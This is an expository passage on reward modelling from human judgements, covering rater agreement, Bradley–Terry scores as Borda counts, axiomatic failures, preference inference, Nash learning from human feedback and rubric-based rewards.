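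To test this procedure, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours in meetings, where they were told not to change a mark just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from the final average. The overall mark usually makes up half of this measure and the other dimensions make up the rest, so 0.10 means a typical gap of a tenth of the scale.

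Each rater's first ratings differed from the final average by between 0.081 and 0.127, and their final ratings by between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.169. First ratings therefore predicted the considered ones fairly well, and better than GPT-5 did. They predicted the order of the critiques even better, with ranking errors of 0.007 to 0.024 against 0.068 for GPT-5, though the sample is too small for much confidence in those figures. Some of the closeness to the average is automatic, because the average includes each person's final ratings.

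Rechecking may have helped as much as the meetings. Before seeing any other person's ratings, Cooper rechecked most of her own, and their distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also consult the ratings of the best AI judges, but felt this helped much less than the rechecking. Asking raters to return to an item is a cheap first step for a developer with little money.

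When raters discussed their large disagreements, most shrank to 0.3 or less. Raters had often read the text or critique differently, or had different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs. Large gaps in correctness scores often came from careless estimates of how many claims were true, and were easy to fix. Three large disagreements remained, and in one of them each side still found the other's reading implausible.

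The dataset's main weakness is that it relies so heavily on one person. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and all but 16 in the larger version. A model fitted to these ratings will largely learn her standard. Three colleagues rated between 103 and 209 of the same critiques, and their ratings differed from her first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159 on average, compared with 0.204 to 0.211 for GPT-5. But the colleagues work on the same project, and philosophers with other training might differ from her more.

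Style is another problem. Raters weren't shown who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a language model had. The models' critiques were disproportionately weak, and the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong, so a reward model could do well on the dataset by recognising each kind of author's style. Untrained judges can instead overrate model-written critiques. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, one untrained judge gave very high marks to 29% of the worst model-written critiques but only 10% of the worst human ones.

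### Agreement in other fields

Comparing these results with other fields is difficult because researchers measure agreement in different ways, and the same ratings can look reliable or poor depending on which measure is reported. In *MedTutor* (2026), three radiologists rated whether a system had chosen suitable keywords. They gave exactly the same mark 41% of the time and came within one point 80% of the time. Their marks had a correlation of 0.71, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34.

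Kappa corrects for chance by the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two doctors each approve 95% of a model's answers. If they approved answers at random, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. If they agree on 92%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.015/0.095, or 0.16. They may agree on nearly every good answer and still disagree about most of the bad ones. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) also found high raw agreement but lower corrected agreement, on models whose answers were mostly wrong.

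In *LOOMSUM* (2026), three raters gave summaries identical marks 69% to 75% of the time. Counting marks within one point of each other as agreement added only about six percentage points, so when the raters differed, it was usually by more than one point. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), the average correlation between raters' marks was 0.70.

Agreement on philosophical critiques may be about as high. Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in the human marks would limit even an ideal judge to a correlation of about 0.85 with them. If raters make independent errors of similar size, two raters' marks should correlate at about 0.85², or 0.72. This conversion is rough, and Cooper's raters spent far more time on each item than most people who rate summaries.

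Doctors often disagree about medical advice. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied 29,511 cases in which at least two physicians judged whether a model's response met a written criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of the cases. For creative writing, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* found that agreement on quality, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and from 0.07 to 0.22 among lay readers.

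Narrow questions can produce almost complete agreement. When raters for *PairPref* (2026) judged whether a user's stated preference applied to a situation, they agreed 99% of the time. They agreed less about which replies were acceptable. A developer can therefore raise agreement by asking an easier question, but that question may no longer cover what makes an answer good.

### What agreement and disagreement are evidence of

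High agreement can come from a shared mistake, as it would if the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument fooled most raters. Developers can also produce agreement by choosing who rates. For three of the 103 datasets of rated arguments, researchers selected raters partly by how well they agreed with other raters. This removes careless people, but it can also remove people who noticed something the others missed.

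*Beyond Agreement* (2025) argues against relying too heavily on agreement between raters in educational AI, and proposes also judging annotations by their effects. For example, marks for a tutor's explanations could be checked against what pupils later learn. There is no such test for philosophical critiques, so assessing their ratings depends more on the reasons raters give.

Disagreement can be just as misleading. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in individual physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points.

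Physicians disagreed on 28% of cases in which the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts, compared with 13% of cases with no such uncertainty. They also disagreed on only 13% of cases in which the medical question had no settled answer. Experts can apparently agree on how a response should handle an open question if they know enough about the patient. This fits the idea that arguments are easier to judge in context. It also suggests clarifying the question and adding missing facts before blaming the raters for disagreement, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

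Most of the remaining disagreement is unexplained, partly because no physician graded the same case twice. Without repeated ratings, it is impossible to distinguish a doctor who has a stable reason to disagree from one who would answer differently on another day. Developers can check this by giving raters some items a second time without telling them.

Some raters disagree consistently because they need different things. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) found that standard measures of summary quality, including AI judges, matched individual readers' judgements hardly better than chance. A patient and a specialist may want different summaries of the same trial without either being mistaken. Averaging their ratings would hide this difference, so it is safer to keep each rater's answers. Only 24 of the 103 argument datasets provide these individual answers.

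### Judgements that survive counterarguments

If neither agreement nor disagreement settles whether a rating is right, a developer can ask whether it would survive the relevant objections. Cailloux and Meinard (2019), in *A formal framework for deliberated judgment*, make this idea precise for a person who wants help with a decision. One argument trumps another if, in her view, it makes the other ineffective. Her view may change with her mood or with what she has just heard, so they consider every perspective she could take:

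- An argument is decisive if no other argument trumps it from any of her perspectives.
- A claim is justifiable if a decisive argument supports it.
- A claim is untenable if every argument for it meets a decisive argument that trumps it from all her perspectives.

A person's deliberated judgement is the set of claims that are justifiable. For example, she may expect rain because the forecast predicts it, then doubt this because forecasts are often wrong. But she may also accept that forecasts are right more often than they are wrong. An argument that includes this reply could be decisive for her, and the claim that it will rain would then be part of her deliberated judgement even if she currently denies it.

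The same test can apply to a rating. Suppose a rater praises the bad critique because Aunt Dahlia's belief contains an "ought", and someone replies that reporting a belief doesn't mean endorsing it. If nothing trumps that reply from any of the rater's perspectives, and the rater has no other ground for the praise, the verdict is untenable by the rater's own standards. The developer can then discard it without appealing to an outside authority or to other raters' opinions.

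Nobody can observe all of a person's possible perspectives, so an analyst collects the known arguments, asks the person which counterarguments trump the supporting ones, and checks whether she accepts the replies. Cailloux and Meinard prove that, under certain conditions, passing this test is enough to identify her deliberated judgement. One condition is that if she wavers over whether an objection works, some further argument trumps that objection. Another is that she will accept an argument that includes the reply to a defeated objection. They call their first set of conditions "quite heroic", and also prove a version in which weaker conditions apply to a smaller set of arguments that covers the topic. The analyst must still judge that this smaller set leaves out nothing important.

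The framework doesn't guarantee one answer. If two equally credible forecasts disagree, both rain and no rain may be justifiable predictions. In reward modelling, when opposite verdicts on a critique are both justifiable, the developer should treat the critique as unsettled, because forcing a choice would add noise. Two raters may also reach different judgements after deliberation, as may have happened with the critique about freedom and missing legs. And a rater who can never see what is wrong with a fallacy will keep her verdict, since the standards are her own.

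Cailloux and Meinard left practical trials to later work, but the meetings that Cooper and colleagues held give some idea of the time needed. If all six raters attended throughout, they spent a combined 45 hours or so on 52 critiques, or more than 50 minutes on each. A developer could have raters discuss a random sample at that length to estimate how often their quick verdicts survive discussion. If 95% survived where the raters agreed at first but only 60% where they disagreed, the quick verdicts in the first group would be good enough for most purposes, and any further discussion should go to the second.

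## Fitting the reward model and reading what it has learned

A developer fits a reward model to the collected judgements, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. The fitted model gives every answer a score even when the judges want different things and so are not estimating a single quality. The developer therefore needs to know what the score measures.

### Disagreement and the Borda count

Suppose 55% of judges rank a prompt's three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. Each judge always answers consistently, so A beats both B and C by 55% to 45%. The developer shows every pair equally often to very many judges and fits the scores. With A's score set to 0, B gets about 0.53 and C about −0.99, so B ranks first.

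| Comparison | Judges who choose this way | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted model predicts that judges will usually prefer B to A, although most judges prefer A. More judgements of the same kind would not change that prediction.

The cause is the way the loss balances its errors. Raising an answer's score raises its predicted win rate against every rival, and the loss is lowest when, for each answer,

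average predicted win rate = average actual win rate

For A, the predictions of 37% and 73% average 55%, which is its actual average. The averages for B and C are 72.5% and 22.5%. An answer with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score, so the scores rank the answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival it beats on each ballot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof and traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

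B may be a reasonable winner, since every judge ranks it first or second, while 45% rank A last. For advice that thousands of people will read, an answer that nobody strongly objects to may well be the best choice. But critics of Borda count have long objected that it favours bland options over distinctive ones, which could matter a lot for essays. A developer who fits Bradley–Terry scores is using Borda count, even if nobody deliberately chose it.

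The winner also depends on which other answers are in the pool. All the judges think C is worse than B, but without C in the comparisons A would come first. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison at random from a pool, and a share c of the pool consists of C. Counting an answer against itself as a tie,

B's average win rate − A's average win rate = 0.45c − 0.05(1 − c)

so B overtakes A once C makes up more than 10% of the pool. A language model often writes the same answer in many slightly different ways, so C's share can grow without any judge changing their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy in which near-copies share a weight that depends on how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to them. The developer must then decide how to measure closeness.

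Many developers clean the data before fitting by reducing the judgements on each pair to the majority verdict, which reverses the result again. In the example, this leaves only A over B, A over C and B over C, so A comes first. Discarding the size of each majority replaces Borda count with another voting rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win.

Neither rule accounts for how much judges care. If 60% of judges slightly prefer one answer and the other 40% think it dangerous, the comparisons may look just as they would if everyone's preference were mild. With only one comparison from each judge, we can't distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each judge are enough under certain conditions. This is another reason to record who made each comparison.

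These choices have larger effects once a policy trains on the scores. With a penalty weight β of 0.1, B's 0.53 lead over A multiplies the odds of B against A by about 200.

### Scores that contradict every judge

In the example above, each answer could have any score. A real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the text so that it can also score new answers, and this creates a further problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies scores that are weighted sums of fixed features. It tests them against axioms for combining the preferences of a group, whereas the coherence axioms concern one person's preferences. One of the group axioms, Pareto optimality, requires that if every judge prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score.

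The example they used to show a violation needs only two features. Call them length and clarity, both measured relative to answer C:

| Answer | Length | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Suppose two thirds of the judges value length and clarity equally and rank the answers A, B, C. The rest care only about brevity and rank them C, B, A. The judges then split two to one on every pair, and the best-fitting scores are equally spaced. A weighted sum of length and clarity can space these answers equally only if it gives clarity no weight, even though most judges value clarity and none dislike it.

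Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each answer. Adding these copies hardly changes the fit. The copy of C is very slightly shorter than C, and its gain in clarity is a little larger than its loss in length. All the judges prefer the copy, most of them because the gain in clarity outweighs the loss in length and the rest because it is shorter. But the reward model scores the copy lower than C because it is shorter.

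Changing the loss function helps little. Ge and colleagues proved that for a broad family of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry, some set of judges and answers produces this failure. The same losses also fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the fit to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if one exists and a weighted sum can express it. Rules that use only majority verdicts can satisfy this axiom, but they all violate Pareto optimality in this setting.

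Ge and colleagues propose a rule that satisfies both. It fills the ranking from the top, taking answers in order of how many other answers they beat by majority vote. An answer gets the next place only if some weighted sum of the features can put it there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule assumes that each judge's ranking comes from such a sum, which may not be true of people.

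A more flexible reward model can still violate Pareto optimality. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) found that this can happen with polynomial scores of any fixed degree and with small neural networks of any fixed width. They compare the problem to allocating a limited budget. When judges disagree, large scores increase the loss, so the fit prioritizes the comparisons that affect the loss most, usually those in common directions or between very different answers. A unanimous verdict on two similar answers has little influence on the fit.

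Hollender and Kraiczy also treat written principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. A violation then means that a less helpful and more harmful answer gets the higher score. They rule this out for weighted sums, under some further assumptions, when the comparisons cover all directions evenly and the answers in each pair are equally far apart. Majority consistency could fail even then. Developers could therefore reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more evenly, but real collections of answers will never be as regular as the proof requires.

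These theorems show that bad cases exist for each size of model, but not how common they are. A large network could easily fit the three answers above. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) provide some evidence from real judgements. They allow a small correction to each answer's weighted sum. The correction is available only for answers in the data, so they also penalise mistakes in the weighted sum itself. On a dataset of deliberations, the resulting weighted sum broke 16% fewer unanimous and majority verdicts than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Such violations evidently occur in practice, and a developer can look for them by checking the pairs on which all judges agreed.

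Better features help only with errors that come from missing information. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, divide the reward model's avoidable loss into two parts:

avoidable loss = loss from features that hide differences + loss from preferences that no score can fit

In their example, two thirds of judges prefer the first of three answers to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If the features can't distinguish the first answer from the third, the model has to predict an even split between them. Richer features let the model distinguish them, but no set of scores can reproduce a cycle of preferences. The best scores the model can assign are all equal, so it still predicts an even split.

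Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too rich as well as too poor, and in their experiments the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. A sufficiently flexible model could ignore the extra features, so they cannot worsen the best achievable fit. The higher losses at large sizes probably come from limits on the model or from the difficulty of finding that fit with limited data. A richer representation also cannot remove disagreement within a group.

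### Differences that judges overlook

A single score can fail even if all the judges would agree after careful thought. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers judges who notice some differences more easily than others. Write R for the value that a judge would give an answer after full consideration. Setting aside habits such as favouring the answer on the left, the model is

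log odds of choosing A over B = attention × (R(A) − R(B))

where the log odds are log(P / (1 − P)) and the amount of attention can vary from pair to pair. An even split may therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that few judges noticed. Developers who use Bradley–Terry treat both cases as a small difference in quality. That is risky for an answer that is fluent but subtly misleading.

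If attention is the same for every pair, it only stretches or shrinks the scores. If it varies, there may be no scores that fit. Suppose that the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and that judges choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time and B over C 88% of the time. The last difference might be easy to see because B and C have the same layout, which makes C's omissions stand out. The log odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. Scores can fit them exactly only if they add up to zero around the circle from A to B to C and back to A, but

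0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0

Every majority is right, so a check for cycles among the majorities would find nothing wrong. Yet the fitted scores depend on which comparisons the developer asked for:

| Pairs compared | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B, B with C | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| A with C, B with C | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0 |
| All three, equally often | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0 |

A is the best answer, but B comes first in the last two cases. A larger sample of the same comparisons would estimate the same scores more precisely.

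Xing also proves that choices alone can't separate value, attention and habit, because any set of values will fit the data if the habits are adjusted to match. Even a developer who knows how attentive the judges are needs many more judgements when attention is low. Finding which of two answers is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 20 judgements if the log odds of a judge choosing the better answer are 0.4, and about 2,000 if they are 0.04. Giving judges more time, or pointing out the passages where two answers differ, may therefore be a much better use of money than hiring more judges.

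Xing looked for such patterns in real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in log odds was cyclic, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance. This is good evidence that no single score fits these votes exactly, but using one lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote. The votes don't show that inattention caused the cycles, because they combine many people and prompts, which can produce cycles by itself.

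### What choices reveal about aims

Suppose a developer could predict every choice a judge would ever make. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that even this would not determine what the judge wants. They describe a person by a reward R, which represents her aims, and a planner p, which turns aims into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. If π is her behaviour, then

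p(R) = π

An observer who knows π completely still has to find both p and R. Consider a rater who has compared 100 pairs of critiques and picked the sounder one 90 times. Several explanations fit her choices perfectly:

- She wants sound critiques, and sometimes makes mistakes.
- She wants unsound critiques, and is very bad at finding them.
- She wants exactly the critiques she picked, including the ten unsound ones, and made no mistakes.
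- She has no aims, and her choices are just habit.

The second explanation comes from the first by reversing two signs. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward. Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

In reward modelling, the same choices can be explained by judges who tend to choose answers with higher scores, or by judges who tend to choose answers with lower scores if each score r is replaced with −r. But a policy trained on the negated scores would learn to write unsound critiques.

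Scientists often face several theories that fit the data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue in four steps:

1. Any explanation that fits already contains the behaviour, because running p on R produces it. No explanation can therefore be much simpler than a description of the behaviour alone.
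2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into "she has no aims" or "she wants whatever she does". These explanations are therefore almost as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Reversing both signs takes very little code, so the intended explanation and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. The intended explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes and how strong each bias is. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. All this detail probably makes it longer than the explanations in step 2.

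The first three steps depend on a programming language in which these operations are short. Someone could design a language in which the intended explanation is a single symbol, but they would have to know the explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann call the fourth step a conjecture. If it is right, a preference for simplicity counts against the intended explanation. Even if it is wrong, simplicity gives no reason to prefer that explanation to its opposite.

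The usual reply is that modest assumptions about people make such neutrality unnecessary. One reasonable assumption is that raters pick the better answer more often than not. Developers already rely on such assumptions to estimate each rater's reliability. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) points out that a well-known method for this amounts to a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with scores r and the other with scores −r. If every rater is 90% reliable under r, the same data fit raters who are 10% reliable under −r. Assuming that most raters are reliable determines the sign of the scores.

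If the developer assumes that raters are rational apart from random error, any habit the raters share counts as something they value, even if it is a mistake. Suppose raters choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. They may value length, or length may mislead them about quality. The developer can add the assumption that length is irrelevant, but that assumption comes from a view about good answers, not from the raters' choices.

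Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think people must share many of them, because people constantly judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree. But the agreement is partial. In research Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People also disagreed about which Allais choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

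Asking the rater is sensible but still requires assumptions. If she says she misread a critique, her statement is more behaviour to interpret, and the developer must assume it is a better guide to her aims than her original choice. Comparing quick verdicts with verdicts after discussion requires a similar assumption. A language model trained on human writing may predict very well which choices people would call mistakes, but someone still has to decide that those people are right. Another approach would explain biases as efficient habits for the environment in which humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this wrongly assumes human goals roughly match what evolution optimises for.

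The reply is therefore right about easy cases. Almost everyone agrees that a rater who falls for a plain fallacy has made a mistake, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt this. It implies only that this judgment is an extra assumption, which the developer should write down. In harder cases, people disagree about the assumptions. If raters prefer moral advice that defers to tradition, some people will call this a bias and others a value, and any assumption that both sides accept will be too weak to settle the disagreement.

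### Learning without a single score

If the difficulty is only that no set of scores fits the judgements, developers can stop using scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer one to the other. Such a model can represent cycles. The policy π then trains to do as well as possible against its strongest rival π′:

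choose π to maximise the minimum over π′ of P(π's answer preferred to π′'s answer)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. No rival can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. Without a penalty for straying from the starting model, this policy is the same as the maximal lottery, a voting method that picks answers at random with calculated probabilities.

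Munos and colleagues describe three kinds of judge, each of whom cares about only one of the three possible comparisons between three answers, so that the majority preferences form a cycle. If the three kinds make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the judges, one answer has a slightly higher Bradley–Terry score than the others, and a policy that maximises the score will always give it. The Nash policy gives two of the answers 35% of the time each and the third 30% of the time. If the first kind of judge became slightly more common than the others, the score-maximising policy would switch entirely to a different answer, while the Nash policy would change only a little.

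Nash learning also loses less when judges' preferences differ in strength. Halpern and colleagues divide the highest average value any policy could give the judges by the average value the method's policy gives them, so lower is better. When judges' choices depend sharply on value, Nash learning's worst-case ratio is at most about half of Bradley–Terry's, and no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can do much better than Nash learning.

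This does not make the Nash policy better for minorities. In the example with 55% and 45% of judges, A beats both rivals, so the Nash policy always gives A. The 45% who rank A last get their least favourite answer every time, whereas Borda count would give everyone their first or second choice. When majority preferences form a cycle, the policy spreads its answers, but two people who ask the same question may get different advice by chance. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that a single answer can guarantee only a 50% win rate, and shows that offering k answers to choose from can raise this to k/(k + 1), or about 67% for two answers.

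Nash learning can also respond to votes in the wrong direction, as Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, prove. Take a cycle in which 60% of judges prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Without a penalty, the policy gives each answer a third of the time. Now let support for A over B rise to 70%. In a cycle of three, the probability of each answer is proportional to the margin between the other two:

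| Answer | Margin between the other two | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 points | 25% |
| B | 20 points | 25% |
| C | 40 points | 50% |

A has gained support, but the policy now gives it less often. C benefits because its strongest opponent, B, has become weaker. This does not happen if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong enough. Holliday and colleagues compare Nash learning with direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. Direct preference optimisation never has this fault, and it gives the same result whichever of two batches of judgements comes first. Nash learning does not guarantee the same result, so a developer who uses it to train in stages would have to justify the order of the batches.

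Without scores, developers also lose a convenient way to inspect what the system has learned. They can't sort a thousand answers from best to worst, and have to compare each one with a chosen set of other answers instead. Munos and colleagues expect a preference model to depend less on which answers appear in its training data than a reward model does, because it takes both answers as input instead of implicitly comparing one with the rest. However, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) states that preference models are accurate only on answers similar to their training data, and often do badly on others.

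The usefulness of Nash learning depends largely on why the judgements form a cycle. If people have different tastes in birthday messages, varying the messages is reasonable, though asking each user what they like would be better. If judges of philosophical critiques have overlooked different flaws in different comparisons, the preference model will learn those oversights, and the policy will produce each flawed critique some of the time. The developer should instead ask the judges to compare the critiques again.

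## Writing criteria down as rubrics

A score fitted to people's choices does not show which qualities of an answer earned it. Developers can make those qualities explicit by writing the criteria down first, as teachers do when they mark essays against a rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. With the finest kind, a grader marks each statement on a list as simply true or false of the answer.

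A rubric is a partial specification. Its author has decided what to look for, but someone still has to judge whether an answer meets each criterion and how much each one should count. Checking whether an answer "explains clearly why the dose should be small" takes much more judgement than checking whether it "recommends a dose of about 150 units".

### From a list to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use rubrics to train a policy directly. The procedure has five steps:

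1. For each prompt, an author drafts 7 to 20 criteria that a judge can check one at a time.
2. The author gives each criterion a weight.
3. The policy writes several answers, and a judge, here a language model, marks each criterion as met or not met.
4. A program turns the marks for each answer into a reward.
5. Training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The usual formula for the fourth step is

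reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

One of their medical prompts describes a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates the full amount as 40 × 65 × 0.3, or 780 milliequivalents, but recommends only about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The table shows four of the seven criteria with their original weights, along with the marks for two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no calculation. Answer B shows the correct calculation but recommends all 780.

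| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full amount | 5 | no | yes |
| Recommends about 150 over four hours | 5 | yes | no |
| Explains why to correct only part at first | 4 | yes | no |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | no | yes |
| Reward | | 9/17 = 0.53 | 8/17 = 0.47 |

Answer A wins narrowly, although answer B recommends more than five times the prudent dose. Swapping the last two weights would have made B win by 0.53 to 0.47. In training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced such numbers with categories, worth 1.0 for an essential criterion and 0.7 for an important one. The first two criteria are essential and the other two important, so A and B would tie. Doubling the dose criterion's original weight to 10 lowers B's score, but only to 8/22, or 0.36, even though B's advice could harm the patient.

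Over a full training run, the weights mattered less than this example suggests. Policies trained without the category labels did about as well on medical questions (38.8%) as policies trained with them (37.2%). Gunjal and colleagues also tried letting the judge weigh the criteria itself by reading the whole list and giving the answer a single score from 1 to 10.

A list of criteria also gives the policy more to learn from than a plain pass or fail. In the training algorithm that most of this work uses, each answer's reward counts only relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt if all its answers get the same reward. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate that if a policy succeeds 10% of the time and writes eight answers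 to a prompt, all eight fail in 43% of cases. When they trained a model to rewrite search queries, a pass-or-fail reward gave different scores to answers to the same prompt in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% for a reward that combined a four-part rubric with measures of search success.

### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical prompts and another 20,000 in science. The main baseline was a policy trained on direct ratings, for which the judge marked each answer from 1 to 10 overall without seeing any criteria. The best rubric-trained policy scored up to 31% higher than this baseline on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physicians' marking criteria, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions. Both gains are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26.2 points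 would count as 31%.

Results were best when the judge read the list of criteria and gave one overall mark, so showing the judge the criteria seems to have helped more than adding up weights.

No doctor or scientist wrote the rubrics for the main experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and its o3-mini the scientific ones, working from reference answers in the existing datasets. The rubrics thus passed on information that the judge giving direct ratings never had. A further experiment on HealthBench prompts helps to separate the two effects:

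| What the judge used during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither criteria nor a reference answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics raised the score by about eight points without a reference answer, and access to a reference answer added about four more. Rubrics written by people did no better than rubrics a model wrote from good answers.

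In both training and the HealthBench test, GPT-4o-mini judged answers against lists of criteria, although physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria. A policy that learned what GPT-4o-mini accepts too easily would have scored higher in both. GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because each multiple-choice question has one correct answer, but the gain there was much smaller.

Direct ratings are also a weak baseline for judging rubrics, since people usually compare answers more reliably than they rate them. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess answers to 30 legal tasks both by rubric and by comparison. The researchers had prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write each answer at three levels of quality, so they knew the intended order. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with that order and 0 means none, the lawyers' comparisons scored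 0.91 and their rubric marks 0.15. The comparisons also took less than half the time. Legal experts had written and reviewed the rubrics, so careless drafting probably doesn't explain the low score. But the result may depend on how the researchers produced the differences in quality, because prompting a model to write worse may change the general impression an answer makes more than it changes how well the answer meets the rubric's criteria.

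### Learning the criteria from people's choices

Lawyers' rankings of memos can reflect a difference that their own checklists miss, so some researchers try to derive criteria from comparisons. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and asks for criteria that explain the preference. The model writes hard rules, which are explicit demands in the prompt such as a word limit, and principles, such as sound reasoning. It then judges the pair using this rubric, and the researchers discard the rubric if the model picks the rejected answer.

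They use the surviving rubrics to train one model that writes criteria from the prompt alone and another that applies them. This pair averaged 70.1% across several tests for reward models, compared with 61.7% for the best existing model of similar size. For some of the science and medical data, however, other reward models had chosen the "preferred" answers, so those rubrics explain the choices of reward models rather than human preferences.

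Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, call their method Rubric-ARM. They train the two models in turn, holding one fixed while the other learns. The judge learns to predict the recorded choices with the help of the rubrics. The rubric writer then gets

reward for a rubric = 1 if the judge picks the answer that people preferred, and 0 if not

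This raised the average to 74.8%, and policies trained on the judge's verdicts improved as well.

That reward doesn't require the rubric to contain the reasons people had. Suppose that people prefer certain critiques for pointing out a false premise, and that these critiques also happen to quote the text they attack. "Points out a false premise" and "quotes the text" then predict the choices equally well, so the rubric writer gets the same reward for either. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) makes the same point about sets of principles, several of which may explain the same choices, and treats this as an inherent limit of inferring principles from such data. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about aims raises the same problem. The judge may also recognise the better answer without help from the rubric. Xu and colleagues require the judge to comment on every criterion, but this doesn't ensure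 that the comments determine the verdict.

Comparisons with human rubrics suggest that models are worse than people at finding the right criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them hard to judge because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers. For a walking tour for elderly people, for example, they would want rest breaks even though the request doesn't mention them. Models picked the better answer about 27 percentage points more often with the experts' criteria than with their own. *RubricRAG* (2026) also found that models' medical rubrics lacked the fine-grained criteria in human-written ones.

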